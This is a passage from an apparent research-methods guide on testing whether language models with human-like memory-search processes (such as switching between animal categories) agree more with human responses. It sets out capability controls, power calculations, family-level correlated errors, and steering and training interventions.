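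Newer models still vary from one training run to another. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that six training runs of a speech recognition system differed in error rate by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on another collection. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that separate runs of larger language models grow more alike again late in training, while runs of smaller ones do not. The runs also agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so chance differences between them could matter most for questions about rarely mentioned animals like the okapi. A study should test several runs of the same model where they exist.

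### Step 3: Control for capability

More capable models may produce more human-like lists and also give more human-like answers to new questions, even if neither causes the other. Among the models that Hou and colleagues tested, a single underlying dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in task scores, and it had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.89 between language models' similarity to human brain activity and their combined score on standard tests. Capability, as measured by that score, would then account for 79% of the variation in similarity, and only the other 21% could improve a prediction already based on capability.

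A partial correlation estimates the relationship that remains after adjusting for capability:

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

Here r is the correlation between process resemblance and agreement, and a and b are their correlations with capability. If r is 0.6 and both a and b are 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so controlling for capability removes most of what looked like a strong link.

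Adjusting for capability works only as well as capability is measured. Suppose that human-like processing and agreement with human responses each have a true correlation of 0.7 with capability and no other connection. Their correlation with each other is then 0.49, and the partial correlation, which controls for capability, should be zero. But if the capability test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that a fifth of the variation in its scores is noise, the two correlations with capability appear as about 0.63. The partial correlation is then 0.16, which falsely suggests a direct link. Using several capability tests would reduce this error.

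How much capability matters also depends on what researchers measure. Across the 45 models that Athreya and Malladi tested, accuracy on silhouettes had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with error consistency. Hou and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently closer to people. The nine largest came close to people on a task that required ignoring a misleading word, but in the matching task they made far more false alarms on ordinary letters than people did.

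Researchers should compare assistants with other assistants, and models without post-training (the further training that turns a language model into an assistant) with each other. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training reduced agreement with human behaviour in every area examined, while models without it kept improving from one generation to the next. Yet Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning, one form of post-training, was associated with more human-like maps of concepts. If post-training makes representations more human-like but responses less so, mixing the two kinds of model could hide a real link.

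Adjusting for capability can also remove part of the effect being measured, because a human-like process might bring a model's responses closer to people's by making the model more capable. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to lose their similarity to brain activity while keeping their ability to predict text. These models did worse on language tasks than control models that kept the similarity. If the same holds for memory search, the adjusted correlation understates the full effect of process. A study should therefore report the correlation both with and without the adjustment.

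To test whether the process score adds useful information, researchers can predict agreement from ordinary fit and capability, then see whether adding the score improves the predictions. They should test this on a family of models left out of the fitting. Hou and colleagues ran a similar check on their own tasks, which they grouped by psychological ability, such as working memory. They tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on each task. For model families left out of the fitting, this reduced the prediction error by about 3%, with a 95% interval from −6% to 6%, so the grouping did not reliably improve the predictions.

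### Step 4: Find enough models

Noise in either score makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation is

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent models they need is roughly

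n = 3 + [2.80 / arctanh(r)]².

By this calculation, a study would need about 73 models to detect a correlation of 0.32. With perfect measurement, the study would observe the true correlation of 0.5 and need about 29 models. Detecting an observed partial correlation of 0.22 would take more than 160.

Improving the measurements is often easier than adding models. If both reliabilities rose to 0.9, the expected correlation would be 0.45 and about 37 models would be enough. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, this would require six times as many lists and about four times as many judgments. Models can easily produce the extra lists. Hou and colleagues achieved reliabilities of at least 0.87 on 12 of their 13 tasks, but only 0.52 on the task in which models bet on their own answers, because most models always placed the same bet.

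The figure of 73 holds only if the models are independent, and related models are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or a basic design, or are similar in size. Two Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that process both images and text. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. The researchers estimate that a vote among all 17 is worth fewer than three independent votes.

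Family membership does not always matter so much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

These results do not mean that a study of 17 models has a sample size of three. Errors that all models share make averaging their answers less useful, but they lower every model's agreement with people by the same amount, so the differences between models stay the same. A correlation across models can mislead if related models resemble each other in both process and agreement with people. One family with unusually human-like lists and answers could then look like several separate confirmations.

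A common approximation multiplies the required number of models by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂,

where m is the number of models per family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how alike relatives are in process and in agreement. With four models per family and values of 0.6 for both, the multiplier is 2.08. The study would then need about 152 models from 38 families. Hou and colleagues had 54 models from 23 families. They calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, which avoids treating relatives as separate evidence.

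Repeated training runs are another source of models to compare. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides 50 runs of the Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, so they should be about equally capable. If the runs with more human-like lists also agreed more with people, capability would be an unlikely explanation. But models this small may name animals poorly. The runs may also vary too little in process to study, because the researchers found that training went much the same way in most of them.

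### Step 5: Change the process

An unmeasured factor could still explain a correlation between human-like processing and human-like responses, however many models a study includes. Many mechanisms can fit the same observations, so *Position* (McCormick, 2026) recommends interventions and new environments to narrow the possibilities, and this step uses both.

Steering can already raise or lower how often a model switches between groups of animals. Researchers could use it to move a model towards the human switch rate and then ask for an unfamiliar list, such as excuses for being late. Suppose people switch in 55% of transitions, one model in 40% and another in 70%. If a human-like switch rate makes responses more human-like, raising the rate should help the first model and lowering it should help the second. Raising the first model's rate past 55% should make its responses less human-like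 again. A general improvement in performance would not produce this pattern.

As a control, researchers should push each model equally hard in a random direction. Leckie and colleagues did this, and they removed any part of the random direction that pointed along the switching direction so that the control could not change switching by the same route. A study of agreement would also need to check that steering leaves ordinary fit and capability about the same and does not just make the model repeat itself. It should also measure agreement on which items people name, because steering could bring the switch ratio closer to people's without making the content of the lists more human-like.

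Steering is less suitable for single judgments, such as rating how typical the okapi is, because a model that gives only one answer may have no switching to alter. Training would suit these judgments better. One version of a model could learn from people's animal lists in their original order, and a control version from the same lists with the words shuffled. Both would see each word equally often, but only the first would learn from the order in which people retrieved the words. Researchers would then need to test both versions on tasks other than the one used in training, as in the process training by Rmus and colleagues.

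The order of people's lists also contains information about which animals belong together, so this version might improve because it learned more about animals rather than because of how it searched. Testing it on unrelated categories, such as excuses, would help separate the two explanations. If it improved only on animals, knowledge would be the more likely cause.

Interventions can give clear results with fewer models, because researchers compare each model with itself. Suppose a change to a model's process alters its answers to 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with 70 moving towards the majority human answer and 30 moving away. Agreement rises by four percentage points. If each altered answer were equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The control should show no such imbalance. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment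 in several model families to show that the effect is general.

### Which results would settle each claim

Before testing each claim separately, researchers should write down how they will score the models and what size of effect would matter. They also need to collect human responses to the exact text the models receive, which Hou and colleagues did not do.

| Claim | Would support it | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
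|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a more human-like process agree more with people on unfamiliar inputs | A positive correlation across many families, repeated with new models | A correlation in only one family or on only one kind of input | An estimate precise enough to rule out any correlation that would matter |
| Process adds information beyond ordinary fit and capability | Better predictions for families left out of the fitting | A gain that disappears with a better measure of capability | No gain, in a study that reliably detects a gain of useful size in simulated data |
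| Making the process more human-like raises agreement | Agreement rises as the process approaches people's and falls beyond that point, with no such change in the control | An equal rise in the control, or a rise only on material like that used in training | The process changes as intended in several families, but any rise in agreement is too small to matter |

Refuting a claim takes more data than supporting it. If a study of 73 independent models found a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would still run from −0.23 to 0.23. Given the reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 assumed above, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of zero would take about 385 independent models, more than researchers are likely to find.
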